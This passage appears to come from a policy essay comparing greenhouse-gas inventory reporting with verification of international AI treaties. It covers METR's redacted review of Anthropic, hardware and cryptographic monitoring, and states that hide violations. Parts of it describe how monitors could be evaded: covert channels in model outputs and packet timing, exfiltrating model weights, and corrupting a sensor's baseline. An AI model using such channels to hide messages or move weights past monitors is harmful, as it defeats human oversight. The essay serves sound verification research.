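Countries publish their inventories in common tables, with a row for each source and a column for each gas. For most sources, a reader can look up how much fuel a country burned and which emission factor the compiler applied, and repeat the calculation. Knowing that a country's power stations emitted 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide gives a rival nothing to copy, and the rival could have worked out most of this from coal trade statistics.

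Some rows in an inventory would reveal a company's business information. Suppose a country has a single factory making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon whose production releases nitrous oxide. If the inventory gives the country's output as 200,000 tonnes, every competitor knows what that factory produced. The compiler can therefore write "C", for confidential, in the cell and add the factory's emissions to a broader category. The national total stays the same, and readers can see from the "C" that a figure exists. Under a code of practice that governments adopted in 2003, reviewers can also see confidential data from industrialised countries, as long as they do not disclose it.

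Military fuel is a larger exception, because fuel records can show how much a country's military aircraft and ships travel. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries, the United States pressed for special treatment of its armed forces. Negotiators agreed that governments would leave emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals and report them separately. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines still have a separate line for these emissions. National totals also exclude fuel for international flights and voyages, including military ones. Other military fuel belongs in the national total, but some governments merge it with civilian fuel and some report little or none.

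Two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that the world's militaries cause about 5.5 per cent of global emissions, with a range of 3.3 to 7 per cent. They had usable data from only a few countries and extrapolated to the rest, partly from the number of military personnel. National inventories already count part of that 5.5 per cent, because the estimate includes the factories that supply the armed forces, which inventories list under industry. If a government hides its air force's fuel by adding it to civil aviation's, its total is still correct. The total is too low only if the government leaves the fuel out, and without better data outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

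Countries have secrets to protect in emissions reporting too, and they mostly do it by merging figures or leaving them out. This is tolerable because the secret parts are a small share of what the treaty covers.

### What a rival could learn from AI data

An AI agreement would be mostly about the secret parts. The table lists the main kinds of data a verifier might ask for.

| Data | Use to a verifier | Use to a rival |
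|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Finding capacity that the declared uses don't explain | Choosing targets for sabotage or attack |
| Size and timing of training runs | Enforcing a compute limit | Learning what scale a new capability takes, and when to expect it |
| Training code, data and methods | Checking that a run happened as described | Copying them |
| Test results for unreleased models | Enforcing a capability limit | Judging how far ahead the developer is |
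| Military and intelligence computing | Ruling out hidden training | Learning what the armed forces are working on |

Facts about chips and data centres differ a great deal in sensitivity. A national total of chips gives away little, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of how many chips the big companies control. Satellites can see large data centres, so their locations are hardly secret, though an exact count of the chips in each building would still help someone planning an attack. Governments could probably report chip totals much as they report military fuel, in figures merged enough to hide the detail.

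Training methods are harder to report openly because rivals can use them. If a developer finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, a rival that learns of it gets twice as much out of the chips it already owns. For a rival with 32,000 H100s, that is equivalent to gaining another 32,000. Combining figures from several runs doesn't help, because a verifier has to examine each run to tell whether it complied.

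Even the size of a training run can give away useful information. When Kaplan disclosed how little compute most of the 2026 Claude models had taken, he also told Anthropic's competitors that they might reach the frontier with less compute than they had assumed.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows what this involves even when a company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, and conducted some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that it saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each, as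 well as test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic described its aim as removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It makes sense that the most informative evidence was also the most sensitive, because an evaluator needs to know how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and what might slow them down, and a competitor would most like to know the same things.

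METR could still publish its main conclusions. It reported an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

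METR was also free to disagree with the company. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The redaction rules also let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This serves the same purpose as the "C" that marks confidential data in a greenhouse-gas inventory.

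But outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of capabilities, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with different choices of analysis, so on its own it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. A university could produce another greenhouse-gas inventory when the EPA stopped publishing its own, but no university could replace METR's assessment if METR lost its access to Anthropic.

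METR needs a company's consent to get access, and it notes that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which was the closest thing in METR's planned review to an entry in a greenhouse-gas inventory.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress read the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. That might work for the American government, which can compel an American company to hand over documents and has its own reasons to keep them secret. The Chinese government cannot subpoena Anthropic, and both Anthropic and the American government would especially want to keep the full report from it.

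### Why secrecy can prevent an agreement

Political scientists studied this problem in arms control before anyone applied it to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could save money by agreeing to build fewer. They argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to assure each side that the other is complying, but inspection can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. Researchers call this the transparency-security trade-off.

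A simplified version of the argument uses four quantities. Let t be how much an inspection reveals, p(t) the chance that it exposes cheating, L(t) the damage to the inspected state from what the inspectors learn, and G what that state gains from the agreement. If the other side insists on a detection probability of at least p*, the two can agree only if some level of inspection satisfies both conditions:

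p(t) ≥ p* and L(t) < G

Suppose a limit on training is worth 10 units to each of two states, and neither will sign unless inspections would catch cheating at least 70 per cent of the time. Counting chips would catch it 30 per cent of the time and do 2 units of damage. Reading the training code would catch it 90 per cent of the time and do 15 units of damage. Counting chips would miss too much cheating for either state to sign, and reading code would leave the inspected state 5 units worse off than it would be with no agreement. The states therefore cannot agree on how to check, even though both would benefit from a limit that both kept and both may intend to keep it.

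Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, American intelligence did use the UN's weapons inspections as cover to eavesdrop on military communications.

For almost every source of emissions, L(t) is close to zero. A foreign expert who reads a country's coal statistics gains no advantage over that country, so governments can keep adding detail until reviewers are satisfied. They may resist for other reasons, such as cost or pride, but openness rarely makes them less secure.

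For AI, the size of L(t) depends on how much a lead is worth. War on the Rocks considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and have it monitored. Both might want this if neither thought a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and if being surprised would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. But if a large enough lead gives its holder a decisive and durable advantage, a state near the front has a strong reason to refuse.

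Better inspection methods can expose the same violations while revealing fewer secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made agreements possible that had not been realistic before, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, as long as engineers first develop affordable ways to check hardware that protect privacy. It also recommends starting with an incomplete system, so that the legal powers and precedents already exist when governments want to close the gaps.

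### Managed access in chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already lets inspectors into sensitive places without showing them everything. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other government cannot refuse, but it can limit what inspectors see and learn through "managed access". Its staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. They may also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If they keep inspectors out of a place, they must make every reasonable effort to show another way that nothing there breaks the treaty.

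The inspected state can therefore negotiate what it reveals, and both sides mainly have to trust the inspectors and their instruments. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants while protecting commercial secrets. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works when the host is suspected of cheating and wants to obstruct.

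Part of this would transfer to AI. Inspectors could count chips in a building where the staff had covered the screens, and they could choose at random which halls to enter. But checking a training run would reveal more than checking for a nerve agent. A laboratory can test a sample for the agent's distinctive residues and ignore everything else. To find out whether a training run complied with the rules, someone has to examine the code and data, which are the secret. Inspectors can also take more than four days to get inside a site for a challenge inspection, and an operator could stop a prohibited run and delete it in minutes.

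### Letting a machine do the inspecting

The main technical answer is to have a computer examine the secret material and tell the humans only the result. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two parts, narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a separate facility whose machines both governments have checked. It would work roughly like this:

1. The hardware in the data centre records evidence of the computing as it happens, in a form that the operator cannot alter afterwards and the other government cannot read.
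2. The operator declares what the chips were doing and keeps the underlying code and data.
3. The other government picks a sample of the recorded work.
4. The operator sends the code and data for that sample to the jointly checked facility.
5. The facility runs the work again, tests whether the result matches the record, and applies the agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs.
6. It reports whether the sample passed, and nothing else.

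The other government receives a list of passes and failures. Both governments must trust the facility completely, because it handles secrets from both countries. If one side had tampered with the facility's machines, it could steal the other's methods or make its own violations pass the tests. Publishing the tests would let the operator see what to evade, but secret tests could contain instructions to leak data.

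Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites, that training methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence services do sensitive work on the same kind of hardware. This makes the estimate more persuasive, though it still depends on governments paying for devices that nobody has built. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's device record what a drone is computing.

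### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the first part of such a scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A verifier who holds only the hash of a message therefore can't read the message, but can later tell whether the operator has produced the original or a substitute.

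The proposed device would sit on the cables connecting a cluster of AI chips to the outside world and process each outgoing packet of data in three stages. First, it overwrites parts of the packet's address label that an operator could use to smuggle out a message. Some of these parts must contain random numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. The operator and the verifier therefore each contribute a number without knowing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. If the operator commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the device compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and gets 1101. Second, the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a code. Third, it calculates a hash of the contents and sends only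 the hash to the verifier.

The verifier can challenge any of these hashes later, and the operator must then send the original data to a confidential facility like the one Harack and colleagues describe. A small sample is enough, as with the random chip checks in Shavit's plan. With 3,200 challenges, a verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

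The design requires unusually little trust. Each side supplies its own parts and monitors the other's with passive splitters, pieces of glass that copy the light in a fibre without altering the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not changed them. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, which matters because experts have no single technique that could assure two hostile states that a chip is free of hidden flaws.

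The weak point is the answers that AI models give to users. Tiny rounding differences between chips mean that a model does not always produce exactly the same text twice, so whoever re-runs the work has to accept small deviations. A cheat can hide a message in them, at about 0.1 bits for each token, or short piece of text. That sounds negligible, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate what it could add up to in a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second:

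200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day. Developers can already make models produce identical text under fixed conditions, and if that works across whole data centres, it would mostly close the larger leak.

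The device monitors data leaving the building, so it would also miss a secret training run whose results stayed inside. Data could also leave by a route the device doesn't cover, such as a hidden radio transmitter or a signal in the power line, so somebody would have to monitor the site physically. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, so funding shouldn't be the obstacle.

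### Three approaches in the US-China paper

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They divide the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and present them as complementary. They add that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. It is encouraging that researchers from both sides could agree on a list, since each government would have to accept equipment and procedures that its own experts had examined.

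The most natural form of oversight is inspection by people, which METR did at Anthropic and chemical inspectors do under managed access. It needs no new technology and could begin before other approaches. It also reveals the most information, because inspectors remember what they have seen, and both sides have to trust them to be discreet.

Some methods use mathematical proofs instead of an inspector. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that uses a zkSNARK. This is a short cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. The company first commits to a particular model, as a hash commits someone to a file. It can then attach a proof to each answer showing that this model produced it. A verifier has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but does not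 have to see the model's weights or trust the company's chips.

But a proof covers only the work it accompanies. If a company proves that a million answers came from an approved model, the verifier still doesn't know what the chips not covered by a proof were used for. It is also harder to prove how a model was trained than to prove which model produced an answer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-based methods for readiness and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature.

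Partly for this reason, some researchers would start with a simpler rule under which monitored chips may only run approved models and may not train at all. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that checking this is probably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits, but warns against relying on this rule alone, because only the harder check would let some training continue. The simpler rule also protects secrets better, because a verifier has no reason to examine training methods if nobody may train.

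Infrastructure-based methods use equipment in or around the data centre, like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed. Some of this equipment would not touch the data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a coil around a chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished AI model, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When he hid training in short bursts between permitted jobs, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

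This is much better than the software readings discussed earlier, which an operator can fake. The sensor shows when a chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but the verifier never handles the code, data or weights. The method's weakness is that both sides have to trust the initial recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and may never raise an alarm. False alarms would also have to be reduced. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted use, and at that rate a site with 1,000 monitored chips would produce about 2,700 a day.

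Ansari finds that cloud companies' billing records are available now but suit a government regulating its own companies, while the methods that rival states would need still require years of research. Counters built into the chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Ansari also notes that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

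AI reports cannot become as open as greenhouse-gas inventories, because a good training method will be worth stealing however accurate inspections become. The public will therefore have to take more on trust. But two governments can verify each other's compliance without publishing anything, and better equipment could let them do so while revealing much less than an inspector would see today. Whether that is enough for rivals to agree depends on how well the equipment withstands a government's attempts to defeat it.

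Until better verification tools exist, the surest way to verify a halt in training without exposing secrets is to switch the chips off. An idle data centre reveals no training methods, and inspectors and satellites can confirm that it is idle. David (in Somerville) (2026) makes this point in a LessWrong overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, and concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen. Governments and companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to pay for the tools, because the same data centres also run AI for more than a billion users.

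## What changes when the reporting party may be hiding something?

A monitoring device that two rival governments rely on has to work even when its operator is trying to defeat it. Greenhouse-gas reviewers seldom have to meet that standard, because their rules and statistical methods are designed for honest mistakes. But deliberate errors differ from accidental ones, and they have appeared in emissions reporting too when someone could profit from a false figure.

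### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The IPCC gives inventory compilers a formula for combining the uncertainties of separate sources into an uncertainty for the national total. Ezcurra (2025), in *Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, a training course from the climate secretariat, presents it in this form:

U(total) = √[(U₁E₁)² + (U₂E₂)² + … + (UₙEₙ)²] ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

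Suppose a country has ten sources, each estimated to emit 100,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 10 per cent. This means there is a 95 per cent chance that a source's true emissions are within 10,000 tonnes of the estimate. The uncertainty of the total is the square root of 10 × 10,000², or about 32,000 tonnes, which is 3.2 per cent of the million-tonne total. This percentage is lower than the 10 per cent for each source because some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

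Now suppose the compiler wants a lower total. The honest estimate for each of the ten sources is 100,000 tonnes, with a range from 90,000 to 110,000, and the compiler enters 90,000 every time. Each entry is within the range, so the compiler can defend each one to a reviewer. But the total is 900,000 tonnes, which is 10 per cent too low and three times the uncertainty the formula gives. If the errors were accidental, the chance of a total that low would be less than one in a billion. Dividing the inventory into 100 smaller sources would cut the calculated uncertainty to 1 per cent, but the total would still be 10 per cent too low.

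The formula fails here because it applies only to independent errors, a condition that Ezcurra states. If every pair of n equal sources has a correlation of ρ, the result becomes:

U(total) = U × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

With ten sources and no correlation, this gives 3.2 per cent again. With perfect correlation it gives 10 per cent, because the errors don't cancel. A compiler who shades every figure in the same direction creates that correlation, and the reviewer can't see it in the tables. Ezcurra lists misreporting among the causes of uncertainty and classes it as a bias, an error that consistently pushes the result one way. But the calculation that countries must perform deals mainly with random errors.

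Cross-checks are good at catching accidents. In one of Ezcurra's exercises, a country's gas consumption for July is missing a digit, so its power stations seem to have turned 363 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Anyone who divides the electricity produced by the energy in the fuel will notice the error, but someone falsifying a figure can do the same division first and make the related figures agree.

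Reviewers also have little reason to look for fraud, given what governments want from them. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of the reviews as building trust between countries and helping them report better. The paper, whose authors include people who helped build the system, notes that "you can only review what is reported".

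### What a sample can catch

An inspector who suspects cheating has to decide where to look. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and one of them is breaking the rules. If the inspector visits k of the N declared sites at random, then:

detection probability = k ÷ N

Visiting ten of the 100 declared sites at random gives a 10 per cent chance of finding a single violation, or 19 per cent if two sites are breaking the rules. If the violation is at a site the country left off its list, the chance is zero even if the inspector visits all 100. A government that plans to cheat can do this calculation too, so more visits to declared sites will push it towards an undeclared one. The inspector therefore needs a way to find undeclared sites.

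A low detection probability can still be enough to deter cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, borrows a rule from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay if:

detection probability × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the loss from being caught must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. According to the draft, secrecy also puts the cheat at a disadvantage. A government that wants to stay in the treaty while breaking it must get past every check, because the inspector needs to catch it only once.

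An inspector can accuse a site that has complied (a false alarm) or clear one that has not (a missed violation). Suppose the inspector compares the computing each site declares with an independent estimate that is typically off by 5 per cent of the site's capacity. Honest sites declare everything, and cheating sites hide 10 per cent of their capacity. The table shows how often each mistake occurs as the inspector tolerates larger gaps before raising an alarm, assuming that errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution.

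| Gap that triggers an alarm | Honest sites flagged | Cheating sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 15% | 0.1% | 84% |

No alarm setting makes both errors small, but an instrument twice as accurate would reduce both to about 2 per cent with the alarm set at 5 per cent.

Climate reviewers hardly need to weigh false alarms against missed cheating. A government can resolve a false alarm with an email and perhaps an afternoon's work, so reviewers can ask about anything that seems odd. In an AI treaty, a false alarm could become an accusation of bad faith between nuclear powers. The working draft points out that a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but cheating becomes safer if the operator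 can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

Even with better instruments, a government has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

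### When emissions reporters had something to gain

National inventories are a poor test of honesty because governments usually gain little by falsifying them. Companies whose reported figures earn or save them money are a better test.

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power companies, which had to hold allowances for their emissions. In March 2022, the environment ministry published accusations against four firms (S&P Global, 2022). It said that Zhongtan Nengtou forged coal tests and advised power companies that had not kept their monthly coal samples to prepare fake ones. The firm's contracts promised to turn clients' allowances from a loss into a profit. The ministry also said that SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, which were supposed to verify reports, ignored obvious fakes, and that Xinuo's staff mainly walked around the sites and took photographs.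 It suspected the fourth firm, a testing laboratory, of falsifying dates and reports. SinoCarbon blamed quarantine rules and said that its clients had deceived it. The other firms did not respond to questions.

The market's rules made it attractive to fake coal samples. According to S&P Global (2022), a company without valid samples had to assume a high carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule of heat. Suppose a power company burns coal that yields 20 million gigajoules a year, and a fake test puts the carbon content at 0.027. After carbon is converted to carbon dioxide by multiplying by 44/12, the company's reported emissions fall from 2.46 to 1.98 million tonnes. At an illustrative price of 50 yuan a tonne, the fake sample is worth about 24 million yuan. A high default encourages companies to test their coal, but it also means that a company that has thrown its samples away can gain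 by inventing some.

The cheating came to light because the government could enter the plants. Reports of Zhongtan Nengtou's falsified data appeared in July 2021, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. Between October and December, the environment ministry sent out 31 teams, which took coal samples, tested them and checked the results against company records (Dialogue Earth). No climate treaty gives foreign reviewers the power to do this.

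The ministry lowered the default carbon content in June 2022. China Daily (2024) reported that a justice ministry official said in February 2024 that some companies were cheating on their emissions data. New regulations that year toughened the penalties, letting the authorities confiscate the proceeds of falsified data, impose a fine of five to ten times those proceeds, and cut a company's free allowances for the next period by at least half, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Releases Carbon Allowance Trading Regulations* (2024).

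A company caught after gaining 24 million yuan from faked data forfeits the gain and pays a fine of five to ten times as much, for a total loss of six to eleven times the gain. By the deterrence rule, if there are no other penalties, cheating stops paying once the probability of detection passes about 17 per cent with the smallest fine, or 9 per cent with the largest. But China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026) puts the maximum fine on companies that obstruct an inspection at 200,000 yuan, even after a revision in August 2026 that raised the minimum and made managers personally liable. If obstruction had no other consequences, a company facing a fine of at least 120 million yuan for faked data would do better to obstruct the inspection.

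A different kind of manipulation appeared in the Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries meet part of their Kyoto targets by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth far more than it cost to burn the gas. A factory making 20,000 tonnes of refrigerant could earn 3.5 million credits if its waste gas amounted to 1.5 per cent of that, and 7 million if it let the waste rise to 3 per cent.

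In 2010 campaigners and researchers reported that some plants seemed to produce more waste gas when it earned credits. The scheme's board held back credits while it investigated, then tightened the rules in 2011, and the European Union barred these credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. The plants' measurements may have been accurate, but the credits also relied on the assumption that the plants would have produced all that gas without the scheme. That assumption was false, and checking the meters would not have revealed it.

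The third case involves the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in making insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that the gas's concentration had been falling much more slowly since about 2012, which implied new production. A year later, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the new emissions, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. No country had declared this production, so inspectors could have visited every declared factory without finding it. Air measurements revealed it because the gas escaped into the atmosphere, but an undeclared training run releases nothing comparable.

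The Kyoto Protocol had tougher procedures than the Paris Agreement's expert review. Reviewers could replace a poor estimate with a cautious one, so that a country would not benefit from bad data. They could also raise problems that went to a Compliance Committee, which had a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch (UNFCCC, 2005). A country that exceeded its target was to lose 1.3 times the excess from its next allowance. But even Kyoto's enforcers mostly dealt with governments that reported badly rather than dishonestly. In April 2008, for example, the enforcement branch barred Greece from emissions trading. Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* lists weak institutions, doubts about staff competence and a lack of capacity to report on time, rather than fraud, as the unresolved problems.

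Emissions reporting therefore works on trust only when the reporting party has little to gain from a false figure. If that party could make money from one, the system needs inspectors, penalties or independent measurements.

### What a secret lead is worth

In the Chinese carbon market, a government with police powers checked companies, and it sent 31 teams to test their coal. Under an AI treaty, the government itself could be the party with the most to hide. The working draft assumes the worst case, in which a government and all of its companies cooperate to break the rules. No higher authority could then send inspectors, as the Chinese government did.

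The possible gain is also much larger than 24 million yuan. A company that secretly trains a better model could take a market from rivals that kept to the limit. A government might gain an advantage in cyberattacks, weapons research or intelligence that its rival could not quickly match. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that restrains itself alone may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Fear of this could tempt a government to cheat even if it would prefer everyone to comply.

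The deterrence rule fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. Suppose a government values a secret lead at 100 units and would lose 50 if caught, because the other side would leave the treaty and resume its own programme. It would then gain from cheating even if detection were certain. The loss from being caught may also shrink as the project advances, since a rival's anger matters less to a government that already has the advantage it wanted. Daley writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

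Leads in AI may turn out to be small and temporary, depending on how the technology develops and how quickly rivals copy each other. The gain from hiding work would then be modest, and ordinary penalties could deter it. But as long as governments believe that secrecy could win them something decisive, better accounting would not remove this difference from most emissions reporting, because it would not change the value of a lead.

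### Six layers and some pessimism

AI verification researchers mostly design their methods to work against a government that wants to deceive. Baker and colleagues, for example, want their six layers of evidence to hold up even when a state is determined to hide violations.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of what they have done, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
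| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and test it against the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and secured chips repeat some of the declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a protected, private way to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
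| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, intercepts and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

The network taps and sensors could work with many existing chips, but the first layer might require replacing insecure ones. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. If each of the six layers independently had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a particular violation, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent.

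This calculation, like the inventory formula, assumes independence. A government that intimidates its scientists could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If the layers that depend on people, including intelligence work, always succeed or fail together, the six layers are equivalent to four and the chance of detection drops to 76 per cent. Taps and sensors also provide no information about chips they are not attached to. For a hidden site, the inspector would depend mainly on people willing to talk, intelligence agencies, and supplementary evidence such as satellite images and chip sales records.

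Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on people. They consider staff-based methods too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful as secondary evidence because governments could set them up quickly. For the main evidence they prefer devices outside the chips, which might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They give satellites and intelligence operations the narrower but essential job of making it harder for a state to submit an incomplete declaration.

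Their pessimistic assumptions about how AI will develop serve the same purpose as the six layers. One assumption is that a future treaty may have to cover even secret work by armed forces and intelligence agencies. An inventory compiler can leave out a small source or merge military fuel with civilian fuel. If a verifier allowed similar exceptions for AI, a cheat would know where to put the prohibited work.

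Baker and colleagues also consider a party that refuses to cooperate. Refusal does not directly reveal a violation, but a treaty could define it as a breach of procedure, and the other parties could presume that the refusing party was hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, a developing country may choose a review without a visit, and reviewers may not question that choice.

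### Why correct totals are not enough

A simpler treaty might ask each country only for totals, such as the compute it used for training and the compute it used to run finished models. According to the working draft, this probably would not stop covert development. Many rules that governments might want concern which models operators run and what they use them for. For example, a treaty might allow companies to deploy only models that had passed agreed tests, or forbid the use of AI for covert influence campaigns. A country could break both rules and still report its totals exactly.

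Totals are weak evidence even for a simple limit on compute. Suppose a country declares 500,000 H100-equivalents at 50 equal sites, and inspectors can measure each site's use to within 5 per cent. If every site understated its use by 5 per cent, inspectors would accept every report, and the country could hide the work of 25,000 chips. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months if the developer could divide a run between sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. An inspector who applied the inventory formula to the 50 sites would believe the national total was accurate to within 0.7 per cent.

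The draft therefore calls for the operator to record every piece of AI work, and for the verifier to sample those records through the kind of private checks described earlier. If the operator misstated every site's figures by 5 per cent, thousands of records would be missing or false, and a random sample would need to hit only one of them. The draft sets a target for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but leaves open whether recording everything is too ambitious. It may be for a treaty with one simple rule, but a treaty whose rules are likely to change would benefit from records detailed enough to test new ones.

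### Looking for what nobody declared

Even detailed records cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, including MIRI's draft treaty and the proposals of Baker, Harack and their colleagues. It sorts the measures in each proposal into those that stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, those that bring newly made chips under monitoring, and those that find existing chips that have escaped it. The proposals have the most to offer on monitored chips. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but two contain no method of finding hidden capacity.

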